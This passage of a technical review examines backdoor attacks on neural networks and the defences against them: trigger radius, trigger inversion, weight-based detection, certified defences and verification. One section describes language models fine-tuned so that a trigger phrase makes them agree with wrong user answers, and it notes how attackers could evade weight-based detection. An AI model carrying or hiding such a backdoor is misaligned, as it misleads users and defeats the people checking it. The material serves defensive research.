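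Networks trained on weak triggers generally responded to stronger ones, sometimes as reliably as networks trained on the stronger trigger itself, but networks trained on strong triggers often failed to respond to weaker ones. An attack could therefore still work when its trigger was strengthened but fail when the trigger was weakened by the same amount.

A linear classifier shows the same pattern, and also how misleading the radius can be. The comparison of bold and faint triggers used two networks. The first, with weights 2, 2 and 1, learned a trigger that adds 0.6 to each of a grey pixel's three values. The second, with weights 10, 10 and 5, learned a trigger that adds only 0.12. In both networks, "truck" trails "dog" by 1.5 on the clean image. The table gives the margin of "truck" over "dog" for each network with each trigger.

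| Network trained on | Trigger radius | Margin with faint trigger | Margin with bold trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold trigger | 0.5 | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| Faint trigger | 0.1 | 1.5 | 13.5 |

Swapping one trigger for the other changes each value by 0.48, which has an L2 size of 0.83. This defeats the backdoor with the larger radius, because the margin falls to −0.9. In the network with the smaller radius, a change of the same size strengthens the attack, even though it is more than eight times the radius. A deep network's margin may not keep rising as the trigger gets stronger, so we can't expect every network to behave this way. But Lin and colleagues observed the same asymmetry across different attacks.

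In one reported comparison, a backdoor trained at full opacity succeeded on 99.65% of images when the test trigger had full opacity, and on 91.62% when it had an opacity of 0.7. Lowering the opacity from 1 to 0.7 moves a patch 30% of the way back to the clean image. The relative radius is the radius divided by the distance back to the clean image, so it is at most 0.3 for the roughly 8% of images on which the full-opacity trigger worked but the faded one failed. We can't conclude anything definite about the radii for the images on which the faded trigger still worked, because a smaller change in some other direction might break the trigger.

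Larger mismatches can stop the attack almost entirely. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues measured each network's lowest success rate over a range of test opacities. Among networks trained at a single opacity, the highest of these rates was 10.61%. Every such network therefore had at least one test opacity at which its trigger barely worked, although triggers usually worked well at opacities close to the one used in training.

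### Counting images and counting alterations

Reese and colleagues describe a backdoor's reach as a probability. They define the backdoor region B as the set of inputs that the network wrongly assigns to the target label once someone adds the trigger. Pr(B) is the probability that an ordinary input is in B. If ten classes are equally common and the trigger turns every image that isn't a truck into "truck", Pr(B) is 0.9. If the trigger works only on dogs, Pr(B) is 0.1, even though its success rate on dogs is 100%.

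They reason that slight variants of a more tolerant trigger work on more inputs, and conclude that Pr(B) rises with tolerance. They don't test this step with measurements, and it doesn't follow from the formal definition, which counts images that receive the trigger, not variants of it. If the exact trigger works on every image outside the target class, Pr(B) is already at its maximum, however much alteration the trigger tolerates.

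To find out how often altered triggers work, we have to vary both the image and the alteration, as we do when we measure a success rate under a specified disturbance. For example, *BELT* measured a success rate of 90.54% on noisy triggered images, but this figure applies only to that kind and strength of noise.

Whether an altered trigger still works can depend on the kind of alteration. Reese and colleagues describe coloured shapes in the TrojAI tests that worked only if they were red, and others that worked only in one part of the image, such as the lower left of a road sign. Such a trigger could withstand heavy noise and still fail when someone repaints or moves it. Moving the white square one pixel to the right, over a background where every value is 0.2, changes 18 numbers by 0.8 each, which gives an L2 size of about 3.4. Half of those numbers lie outside the original trigger region,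 so the trigger radius doesn't cover this change.

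## Does the radius predict whether a backdoor will be detected?

The radius only partly predicts detection, and mostly for detectors that use trigger inversion. In tests of ten attacks, Zhu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse usually detected backdoors more easily when their mean trigger radius was large. But ten attacks are too few to show how strong the relationship is, and detectors that analyze a network's weights may not depend on the radius in the same way.

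### How trigger inversion works

A search for the trigger radius starts from a triggered image, whereas a defender using trigger inversion starts from clean images and doesn't know what the planted trigger looks like, where it is or which label it forces.

Neural Cleanse stamps each candidate onto the images with the usual formula, but the mask M and the pattern Δ are now unknown. For a suspected target label y, Wang and colleagues look for the mask and pattern that minimise

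Σ loss(y, f((1 − M)·x + M·Δ)) + λ·|M|

where the sum runs over the clean images x. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y, so it is low when the candidate forces y on most images. |M| is the L1 norm of the mask, or the sum of its entries, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask.

Without the penalty, the search could return a useless solution that sets every entry of M to 1 and pastes a photograph of a truck over every image. On CIFAR-10 that mask has a size of 1,024, one for each pixel, while the mask of the white square has a size of 9.

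A gradient search would have no gradient to follow if each mask value had to be either 0 or 1, so Wang and colleagues allow every value in between and let the search change them gradually. They also adjust λ during the search to keep the candidate trigger working on more than 99% of the clean images. The search returns the smallest mask it finds, but a smaller one may exist.

### How small is suspicious?

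If the white square turns every image into a truck, the smallest possible mask for "truck" has a size of at most 9, because the planted trigger is itself a solution. The other labels have no planted trigger, so their masks should be larger. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the masks it finds for all the labels.

Suppose the masks for the nine clean labels have sizes 62, 70, 74, 78, 80, 84, 88, 92 and 97, and the mask for "truck" has a size of 9. The median of all ten sizes is 79, and their median distance from it is 9. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation for a bell curve, which gives about 13.3. The anomaly index of "truck" is its distance from the median divided by this result, or 70/13.3 ≈ 5.2. The next smallest mask has an index of 1.3, and "truck" is the only label whose index exceeds the threshold of 2.

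In this example, the defender would flag any "truck" mask smaller than about 52, even though the planted one has a size of 9. The defender can therefore detect the backdoor with a very rough copy of the trigger, if the search finds one.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and compared the recovered masks with the planted ones. All six networks had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2.

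| Network | Size of planted mask | Size of recovered mask | Recovered as share of planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 | 75% |
| German road signs | 16 | 14.7 | 92% |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.8 | 91% |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171.1 | 30% |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16% |

Every recovered mask was smaller than the planted trigger, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the penalty removing pixels that the backdoor doesn't need. Tolerance may therefore make the trigger easier to find and then let the search shrink it further. In the last two networks, however, the recovered pattern appeared in a different part of the image, so a radius measured around the planted trigger doesn't describe that pattern.

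The method also made mistakes. It flagged 23 clean labels in the YouTube network, which has 1,283 labels, and one in Trojan Square.

### Why tolerance could help the search

Suppose a trigger is a single grey value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the loss slopes towards it only where the backdoor already works. A backdoor that tolerates changes of up to 0.25 works from 0.25 to 0.75, which is half of the range. A search from a random value has a 50% chance of starting in that region, and with five searches there is a 97% chance that at least one does. If the backdoor tolerates changes of only 0.025, the region covers 5% of the range, and the defender needs 59 searches for a 95% chance.

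The size of each step matters too. A step of 0.1 can skip over the narrow region, which is 0.05 wide, but not over the wide one. Zhu and colleagues expect a small radius to hinder inversion for both reasons, since the search needs more starting points and smaller steps near the trigger. More starts add a lot of computing time. On the YouTube network, Neural Cleanse took about 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours for all of them.

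This argument assumes that the loss starts to fall at the radius, where the label changes, but the loss may start to fall well before that. One network's "truck" score might rise steadily as a patch becomes more like the trigger, while another's stays flat until just before the label flips. Both could have the same radius, but a gradient search would find the first network's trigger much more easily.

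Zhu and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse on BadNets backdoors trained to have a small radius. They tried three optimisers and a range of learning rates, which control the size of each search step. Smaller steps should have helped if overshooting were the main problem, but at the lowest rate, 0.0001, Neural Cleanse still did little better than guessing. This suggests that the starting position is the main obstacle, although a search with tiny steps may also run out of time before it reaches the trigger.

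### The evidence from ten attacks

Zhu and colleagues measured detection with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher suspicion score from the detector than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means every backdoored network scores higher than every clean one. Unlike a count of alarms, the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold such as 2.

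For each of the ten attacks, researchers trained ten clean and ten backdoored networks on CIFAR-10 and calculated Neural Cleanse's AUC. They then plotted the AUC against the mean trigger radius, estimated by L-BFGS search. A straight line through the ten points accounts for 60% of the variation in AUC (r² = 0.60).

An r² of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation r of about 0.77. We can check how precise this estimate is with ten points by using Fisher's transformation, which converts r to atanh(r) ≈ 1.03, with a standard error of 1/√(10 − 3) ≈ 0.38. The 95% interval for atanh(r) is 0.29 to 1.77, which converts back to roughly 0.28 to 0.94 for r. Squaring these limits shows that the radius could account for between 8% and 89% of the variation.

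Training more networks per attack wouldn't narrow this interval much, because the comparison is between attacks and there would still be only ten. It would, however, make each AUC more precise. With ten networks of each kind, an AUC near 80% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. This noise usually weakens the measured correlation, so the true one may be stronger. The interval is also calculated as if the ten attacks were a random sample, but they are a selection of published methods.

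The attacks differ in trigger size as well as radius. Neural Cleanse looks for small masks, so it is badly suited to triggers that cover the whole image and may miss them whatever their radius. A trigger blended into every pixel at a weight of 0.2 has a mask size of about 205, compared with 9 for the white square. If the whole-image triggers in the sample also had small radii, as faint ones must in the L∞ norm, trigger size alone could have produced much of the correlation.

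Contrast could hide a relationship between radius and detection, whereas trigger size could create one. A patch blended at 0.2 can't have a large radius, because a small change restores the original pixels. But its mask has a size of only 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, so it incurs a smaller size penalty than the opaque patch, and Neural Cleanse might find it more easily.

The radius also depends on the network's confidence in the target label. It can be small because the network's scores change steeply near the trigger, or because the target label starts with only a narrow lead. The sample included a low-confidence attack, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument about steepness doesn't fit such backdoors.

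Zhu and colleagues also ran a better test, which changed the radius while keeping the trigger the same. Backdoors trained to have a smaller radius kept their success rate and were harder to find by inversion. Neural Cleanse's AUC for BadNets on CIFAR-10 fell from 79.9% to 54.7%, although Pixel, a stronger inversion method, still reached 80.2%. In a related experiment, they produced BadNets backdoors with several radii, and the AUC rose with the radius but remained low throughout.

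These results are more convincing than the correlation, because the trigger's size and contrast can't explain them. Training may still have changed something besides the radius that also affects inversion.

The precision of the published AUCs is hard to judge. Zhu and colleagues report training two clean and two backdoored networks for each dataset and network design. That gives four pairs of one clean and one backdoored network, so an AUC could only be a multiple of 12.5%, counting a tie as half. A figure of 79.9% must come from more networks or from an average over repeated runs.

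### A theorem that gives negative probabilities

Zhu and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem about a one-dimensional search (Theorem 1). The loss is piecewise linear over an interval from a to b, and some of its pieces form a basin around the best solution, which represents the planted trigger. The search starts at a random point and takes n steps. By assumption, steps inside the basin are too small to leave it, so a search that enters the basin remains there.

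To calculate the chance of success, we need only two quantities. One is q, the probability of starting outside the basin. The other is p, the probability that a search outside the basin enters it on the next step. In the paper's notation, q = 1/(B₁(b − a)) and p = B₁B₂, where 1/B₁ is the total length of the pieces outside the basin. B₂ reflects how easily a search can jump in from those pieces. After n steps, the search is still outside only if it started there and missed the basin n times, which has probability q(1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of success is therefore

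1 − (1 − B₁B₂)ⁿ / (B₁(b − a))

The published theorem has a different formula:

1 − (4 − B₁B₂)ⁿ·(1 − B₁B₂) / (B₁(b − a))

Since B₁B₂ is a probability, 4 − B₁B₂ is at least 3, and the whole expression soon becomes negative as the power it is raised to increases. The table compares the formulas for q = 0.9 and p = 0.1.

| Steps | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.16 | 0.19 |
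| 10 | About −659,000 | 0.69 |
| 20 | About −537 billion | 0.89 |

The proof goes wrong when it raises a two-by-two matrix of transition probabilities to the nth power. It cites the Cayley–Hamilton theorem but leaves out the determinant. It also uses 4 − p instead of 2 − p for the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The calculation doesn't need the theorem, because each step multiplies the probability of being outside by 1 − p.

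The qualitative conclusion still holds after the correction. Suppose the interval has length 1 and the basin grows from 10% to 30% of it, with B₂ unchanged. Then q falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and p rises from 0.1 to about 0.13, so the probability of success after ten steps rises from 69% to 82%. B₂ contains another error. It uses the length of the piece that the search leaves, but the proof's own rule requires the length of the piece it enters. Correcting this would, if anything, increase the advantage of a wide basin.

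However, the model is far simpler than trigger inversion. It treats all points outside the basin alike and lets the search continue, so even the narrower basin gives a 99.5% chance of success after 50 steps. A real search can settle in the wrong basin and never leave. It also has to find 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values on CIFAR-10, instead of one number. The theorem is about the width of a basin in the loss. Zhu and colleagues expect this width to grow with the trigger radius, but they don't prove it.

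For searches in many dimensions, Zhu and colleagues rely on a known result about functions that satisfy the proximal Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Under this condition, each step removes at least a fraction μ/L of the remaining excess loss. L limits how quickly the gradient changes, and μ sets a minimum steepness for a given excess loss. They conclude that a steeper network slows the search, but doubling the loss everywhere doubles its steepness, μ and L, which leaves the guaranteed rate μ/L unchanged. The condition also rules out getting stuck in a poor local minimum, so the result is little help in judging whether inversion finds the planted trigger at all.

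### Different detectors, different rankings

In the results that Zhu and colleagues report for ordinary backdoors on CIFAR-10, inversion methods don't all rank the backdoors in the same order, as they should if the radius determined how easy a backdoor was to find by inversion. The attacks include Composite, which builds its trigger from features of ordinary images, and DEFEAT, which uses a nearly invisible change. The inversion methods include K-arm.

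| Attack | K-arm AUC | Pixel AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 70.1% | 85.2% |
| DEFEAT | 77.8% | 69.6% |

Pixel did much better on Composite, while K-arm did better on DEFEAT. The same reversal appears on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. No single number for each backdoor, including the radius, could predict both orders.

The TrojAI programme also found large differences between inversion methods. In its February 2021 round on image classifiers, three teams achieved AUCs of 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93, according to Reese and colleagues. All three were tested on the same round's networks, so the radii can't account for the differences in AUC.

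Inversion can also fail by finding a pattern that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues report that ordinary training often creates "natural" trojans, patterns that force a label because the network has learned a misleading shortcut. When Zhu and colleagues inverted networks whose backdoors had a small radius, the recovered patterns often worked on clean networks too, so the search had probably found natural weaknesses instead of the planted trigger.

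### Detection from the weights

Some detectors examine a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for traces of poisoning instead of searching for a trigger. One TrojAI team calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean and spread of its weights, and trained a classifier to separate clean networks from backdoored ones. The classifier's AUC was 0.95 or higher in five of seven rounds, covering malware detection, language and game-playing agents. It was 0.75 for object detection and 0.72 in the last malware round.

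Another method applied logistic regression to the weights themselves. A network's hidden units have no fixed order, so two networks that do the same thing can store corresponding weights in different places. Sorting the weights within each block removes this mismatch but discards their positions. On ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, a design that Zhu and colleagues also used, sorting raised the AUC from 0.71 to 1.00. But the method learned from about 250 networks already labelled as clean or backdoored, whereas Neural Cleanse needs only the suspect network and some clean images.

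The radius may matter differently for a detector that looks for unusually large weights. The two earlier linear classifiers had the same margin of 1.5 on triggered images, but one had trigger weights of 2, 2 and 1 and a radius of 0.5, while the other had weights of 10, 10 and 5 and a radius of 0.1. Such a detector would find the second backdoor more easily, even though its radius is smaller. In a deep network, the backdoor's effect can be spread over many layers, so a smaller radius may not make the backdoor easier to find, but there is no general reason to expect a small radius to hide it from this kind of detector.

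Zhu and colleagues tested five detectors that they classify as weight analysis, on ordinary backdoors and on versions trained to have a smaller radius. Only Trojan Signatures relies purely on weights. With the smaller-radius backdoors, its AUC fell from 68.9% to 60.5% on CIFAR-10, rose from 67.3% to 68.0% on MNIST and fell from 66.2% to 65.1% on Tiny ImageNet. With ten networks of each kind, each AUC has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the results are compatible with no effect or a fairly large one.

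The radius, or something that changes with it, may affect more than inversion. Activation Clustering, another detector in the group, examines the signals inside a network as it processes images. On the Adaptive-Blend attack, its AUC fell by an average of 9.3 percentage points across the three datasets when the radius was smaller, compared with an average of 9.2 points for the four inversion methods.

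That would fit the argument by Reese and colleagues that tolerance makes a backdoored network statistically easier to tell from a clean one. But tolerance affects only one of the four quantities in their bound on the statistical distance between the two networks. The other three measure how heavily poisoned training over-represents triggered inputs, how rare those inputs are in ordinary data, and how far the backdoor changes the network's outputs. Two backdoors with the same tolerance could differ greatly in all three.

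Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on small networks with reference networks for comparison, and was much less effective on large, complex ones. A large network can store a backdoor as many tiny changes that are hard to distinguish from normal variation. On one object-detection round, the logistic regression method had an AUC of at most 0.56, while an inversion method reached 0.93.

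### Reading a trigger from a language model

The detectors above classify a network as clean or backdoored, but its weights can sometimes reveal the trigger as well. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities. In the backdoored models, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" at the start of a question made the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested.

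The method subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect model, which gives a matrix of differences, ΔW, for each part of the network. For every token (a word or word fragment) in the model's vocabulary, Khilar calculates ‖ΔW·x‖, where x is the signal that the token normally sends into that part. A large value means that fine-tuning changed how the network responds to that token.

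These raw values are misleading, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens even in clean models. In two unrelated clean models, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's value lies above its average in a handful of clean models. The method reports the token with the highest score in any layer it scans. For "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger".

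The method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, without running the suspect models. But the 14 models used only six trigger phrases and two widely used language model designs of modest size. Even if the results were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate of about 80%.

Khilar didn't measure a radius, and the definition is hard to apply to text because words can't change by arbitrarily small amounts as pixel values can. The study therefore can't show that detection from weights is independent of the radius. It does show that a defender can find a trigger without searching for inputs that activate it, and so can avoid the difficulties that a small radius creates for a gradient search.

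The trace in the weights also differs from the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. Attackers who knew the detection method could evade it without weakening the backdoor. However, in every model trained to suppress the score, the trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of the network.

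In TrojAI's language model rounds, a method called BAIT also detected backdoors without needing to find the trigger. It searches for the text that the attacker wants the model to produce, and it achieved an AUC of 1.00. Reese and colleagues still consider large language models an unsolved problem, because triggers can be abstract ideas or features of a conversation.

Inspecting weights also has theoretical limits. Khilar cites cryptographic constructions for backdoors that no efficient detector can find from the weights. These constructions assume that the attacker sets the weights directly, so they don't show that an attacker who can only poison the training data could do the same.

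## What do certified defences against backdoors guarantee?

Certified defences place proven limits on what an attacker can achieve, but the meaning of "certified radius" can vary widely between papers. The radius may bound the size of a trigger, the number of poisoned training images or the change to a network's weights. All three differ from the trigger radius, which describes a backdoor that already exists.

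### Smoothing over the training data

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, applied randomized smoothing to training. The defender makes N copies of the whole training set, rather than of one test image, and adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every image in every copy. The defender then trains a network on each copy and combines their predictions by vote.

Suppose an attacker has added a pattern δᵢ to training image i, with δᵢ = 0 for the images left alone. The vote on a test image is the same as it would have been without these patterns if

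√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Sizes are measured in the L2 norm, and pA and pB are the probabilities of the most likely label and the runner-up, as in ordinary smoothing. The right-hand side is RAB's certified radius. If r images carry the same pattern δ, the left-hand side is √r·‖δ‖, so the pattern must be fainter for the guarantee to hold when the attacker poisons more images.

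For CIFAR-10, Weber and colleagues used 1,000 networks and σ = 0.2. Even if all 1,000 networks agree, the radius is about 0.49 at 99.9% confidence. This radius covers a pattern of size 0.1 on up to 24 training images. The white square has a size of about 4.2 if every pixel value underneath it is 0.2, so it would exceed the radius on a single image.

The guarantee is also limited because the comparison removes only the patterns added to the training images. The test image still has the trigger, and the training labels stay as the attacker left them. If the attacker stamped some images of dogs and relabelled them as trucks, the comparison is with networks trained on the same images without the stamp, still labelled as trucks. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still do harm by changing labels alone.

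Their certified accuracy also requires the guaranteed label to be correct. They calculated it only for triggered images that had fooled an ordinarily trained network, so that network scores 0%. The ranges in the table cover three triggers, each with an L2 size of 0.1: one altered pixel, four altered pixels and a faint pattern over the whole image. ImageNette is a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

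| Dataset | Networks trained | Certified accuracy | Accuracy measured without proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 23.1–24.1% | 39.6–41.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 24.1–24.5% | 42.8–42.9% |
| ImageNette | 200 | 9.2–15.9% | 29.9–38.6% |

Training so many networks was feasible partly because they were pretrained and needed only fine-tuning, which for CIFAR-10 used 0.1% of the training data, or 50 images. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was about 57%, slightly below the 60% of an ordinary network trained in the same way. However, the proof covered only about a quarter of the attacked images, and only for very faint triggers.

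In *Cert-SSBD*, Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to improve on this by choosing a separate noise level for each image, because images lie at different distances from the decision boundary. Heavy noise can push an image near the boundary into the wrong class, while an image far from it could tolerate more noise and get a larger certified radius. The standard proof no longer applies when the noise varies between images, so they store the region certified around each image and adjust new regions to avoid overlapping the old ones. An image's certified radius may then depend on which images the system has already processed.

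### Counting poisoned training images

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) uses "certified radius" to mean a number of training examples. The defence divides the training set into separate parts and trains one network on each, so a poisoned example can affect only one network. For each test image, a verifier then tries to prove that no permitted change to the image would alter a network's prediction. If the proof fails, that network abstains.

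Suppose 100 networks examine a photograph of a dog. The verifier certifies 70 votes for "dog" and 10 for "truck", and the other 20 networks abstain. In the worst case, the trigger turns all 20 abstentions into votes for "truck", and each poisoned example turns one more "dog" vote into a "truck" vote. With 20 poisoned examples the result is 50 to 50, and a fixed rule for ties favours "dog". The certified radius is therefore 20, and in general it is

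(certified votes for the leader − certified votes for the runner-up − abstentions) / 2

rounded down, with 1 subtracted from the top line if the rule for ties favours the runner-up. Each added or deleted example counts as one, and a modified example counts as two, because it amounts to a deletion and an addition. A radius of 20 therefore covers 10 modified images.

This guarantee is broader than RAB's. The attacker may choose any image and any label for the poisoned examples, and the prediction on the triggered image is still guaranteed to match the one a cleanly trained network would make on the clean image. The guarantee also involves no sampling, so it holds with certainty if its assumptions do. One assumption is that training twice on the same data gives exactly the same network. Zhang and colleagues say that fixing the random seeds ensures this, but rounding can still differ between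 runs.

PECAN computes a certificate in seconds, whereas BagFlip, an earlier defence based on smoothing, takes hours. However, PECAN needs networks that are easy to verify. Zhang and colleagues used four-layer fully connected networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 because their verifier abstained more often on deeper and more complex ones. In a test on malware detection, PECAN reduced an attack's success rate from 66.37% to 1.18%.

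A certificate can also be a pair of numbers. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) calls a system (R, ρ)-robust on a test image if its prediction stays the same after any R changes to the training set combined with any change of size ρ to the image. The proof uses differential privacy, a theory for bounding how much a few training examples can affect the output of a randomised procedure. The defender adds noise both during training and to the test image, and the proof combines the resulting limits into one.

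One of the paper's formulas applies to networks trained on separate parts of the data, with noise added to the test image. With two labels, 100 networks and a 95% probability for the leading label, the formula certifies the prediction against 44 changes to the training set if the attacker can't alter the test image. If the attacker can also alter the image by half the standard deviation of the noise, the number falls to 38.

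The experiments cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some versions require the defender to train many networks, the number of cases to check grows with R, and the added noise can reduce accuracy. The paper also corrects an earlier certificate based on differential privacy, which did not account for how the effect of poisoned examples grows with their number. Such a mistake can make a published radius too large even when every experiment is sound.

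Other recent work extends certificates from images to text and graphs. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* measures changes to text by the number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring characters. Its method searches for vulnerable passages to randomise first, and smooths the model's parameters without needing the poisoned training data. Kato, Meguro and colleagues (2025) study networks that classify graphs in *Flexible Noise Based Robustness Certification Against Backdoor Attacks in Graph Neural Networks*. They object to adding the same noise to a whole dataset, and their objection is similar to the one Qiao and colleagues raise for images.

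### A guarantee that a detector will sound the alarm

All these defences require control over training, but *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) is for a user who has only a finished network and a small set of clean images. It proves that its detector will catch every backdoor that meets a certain condition, even if the attacker controlled the whole training process.

The detector calculates a statistic called local dominant probability. It takes one correctly classified image from each class, makes many noisy copies of each and records the share of copies that receive each label. It then averages each label's share over the images and keeps the largest average. In a clean network with ten classes, most copies keep their own image's label, so each label averages about 10%. Suppose a backdoor makes the network label 40% of the copies of each of the nine other images as "truck", along with all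 copies of the truck image. The average for "truck" is then (9 × 40% + 100%)/10 = 46%, which is suspiciously high.

To decide how high is too high, the defender trains "shadow" networks on the clean images and calculates the same statistic for each. The alarm threshold s is one of the higher values among them. The detector is certain to sound the alarm if

Δ < σ·(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

Δ is the largest L2 size of the trigger on any of the chosen images. π measures noise tolerance. It is the lowest share, across the chosen images with the trigger added, of noisy copies that receive the target label. By the same argument as in ordinary smoothing, when the trigger is removed, a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ) of the noisy copies of each clean image still receive the target label. This bound holds for every chosen image, so if it exceeds s, the average share does too.

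Detection of a tolerant trigger is therefore certain if the trigger is small enough. Xiang and colleagues used σ = 1.14 for CIFAR-10 in one experiment. With that value, s = 0.5 and π = 0.95, the condition covers triggers up to a size of about 1.9. The white square has a size of 4.2, so π would have to be about 0.9999 for the condition to cover it.

The trigger radius can't replace π. Noise with σ = 1.14 has a typical L2 size of about 63 over a CIFAR-10 image, which is more than the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. No trigger radius is that large, so even an exact measurement of the radius would not guarantee that the trigger still works under such noise. The condition also depends on the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. If the detector flags nothing, this rules out only the backdoors that would have met the condition.

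The main test used 50 backdoored networks per dataset. Each network had a random trigger of L2 size up to 0.75 and an attack success rate of at least 90%. GTSRB contains German road signs, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Detection guaranteed | Backdoors detected | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| SVHN | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
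| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% |

These are the best results over a range of settings. For the first three datasets, the best setting discards the highest 20% of the shadow values as outliers, which lowers the threshold. With 100 shadow networks, the threshold is then the 76th smallest value, so the detector would flag 24 of the clean shadow networks. Xiang and colleagues argue that properly trained clean networks have lower values than the shadow networks, and the table mostly supports this. But in a second experiment with the same setting, the detector flagged 25% of clean CIFAR-10 networks.

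That experiment used more familiar triggers. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covered every backdoor with a faint chessboard pattern, 40% of those with a blended pattern and 25% of those with a BadNets square. The detector caught 75% of the BadNets backdoors. Xiang and colleagues attribute the low rates for BadNets to the size of the trigger. The detector misses WaNet, the warping attack, and the guarantee doesn't cover it, because its trigger stops working when noise is added, though adding noise to test images also disables the attack.

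Certified detection and certified training can both fail to cover bold patches. RAB's condition fails when the trigger is large, and a larger trigger also makes the detector's condition harder to satisfy, so even a white square, one of the simplest triggers, can fall outside both guarantees. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the two approaches might eventually cover every attack, because a backdoor would be either strong enough to detect or weak enough to disable, but that would require closing this gap.

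### Proving that no trigger exists

A verifier could instead prove that a trained network has no working trigger of a given size. This is harder than computing a trigger radius because the trigger's position and pixel values are unknown, and the same trigger has to work on many images.

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) combine a proof about a few images with a statistical test. They try to prove that no three-by-three patch could force a chosen label on all K images in a random sample. For each position of the patch, they use abstract interpretation to calculate bounds on the network's outputs over all possible values of the patch's nine pixels. From these bounds they derive conditions that the patch must satisfy to force the label on each image. If no patch in any position can satisfy the conditions for all K images at once, the sample is safe.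 Otherwise, the program searches for a patch that does and tests it on the network.

The statistical test extends this result to other images. A patch that works on 90% of images fools all five images in a random sample with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so if such a patch exists, at most 41% of samples can be safe. The program keeps drawing samples until there is strong evidence that more than 41% of all samples are safe. With the error rates set to 1%, this takes at least 95 samples, the number needed for the label "0" on one of the small networks tested. Although the program proves individual samples safe, its final verdict is statistical.

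Pham and Sun, working with MNIST, first tested whether any patch could fool a network on every image in a fixed set of up to 100. They ruled this out for 455 of 510 combinations of network and label. The networks included convolutional ones and a fully connected one with 1,024 units in each hidden layer, which took almost four hours per label to check on average. The guarantee is weak because it does not rule out a patch that fools 99 of 100 images.

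They tried the stronger 90% claim on six networks with between 10 and 50 units per hidden layer. Using samples of five images, they verified every label for three networks and nine of ten labels for a fourth. For one of the other two, verification reached the ten-hour limit on every label. When they lowered the required success rate to 80%, the program also found working patches for two labels in a network that nobody had backdoored, because it searches for any patch that works, whether or not someone planted it.

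*VPN* (Sun, Usman et al., 2022) uses existing verifiers for a similar search. The program picks an image, a patch position and a label, then uses the verifier to find pixel values that make the network output that label. It tests the resulting patch on the other images. If the patch fails on too many of them, the program excludes those exact pixel values and runs the verifier again. Because pixel values are continuous, the verifier can keep returning slightly different patches until time runs out. The published algorithm treats a timeout the same as a proof that no patch exists, so its verdict that a network has no backdoor is a proof only if no search timed out.

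The patches that the program finds are more dependable, because anyone can test them. To find patches that work on larger networks, the researchers trained small networks on the same poisoned data and searched those. Four patches found in networks with 10 or 20 units per layer worked on about 95% to 97% of images in those networks. The same patches worked on 40% to 81% of images in two convolutional networks, the larger of which had 746,138 parameters. But a proof that a small network has no trigger would not carry over to a larger one, which might have learned a backdoor that the small one did not learn.

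### A radius in the space of weights

We can also hold the image fixed and ask how far the network's weights must move before the prediction changes. Evans and Tanner study this in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) because some backdoors stay dormant until a user compresses the network, for example by pruning, which sets some weights to zero.

Their general bound is the steepness argument again, with weights in place of pixels. If φ is the margin of the current label and L limits how fast the network's scores can change with the weights, a change that alters the label must have an L2 size of at least

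φ / (√2·L)

The bound applies to any design and to changes in several layers at once. For a single layer, there is also an exact formula for the size of the smallest change that produces specified new scores. If one image sends a signal z into the layer and the layer's output has to change by v, the smallest change to the weights has size ‖v‖/‖z‖. The formula requires the later layers to be invertible near the current output. In a five-layer toy network, the formula gave 0.104 for the fourth layer, and the smallest change that training found was 0.110.

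One test of the general bound used a ResNet-18 with a backdoor that pruning activates. For one image, the margin was 2.55 and the estimated steepness about 564, so the bound is 2.55/(√2 × 564) ≈ 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights produced a weight change of 0.0020, which is below the bound, and the predicted label stayed the same. The label changed only when pruning reached 17%, where the weight change was 0.0914, almost 30 times the bound.

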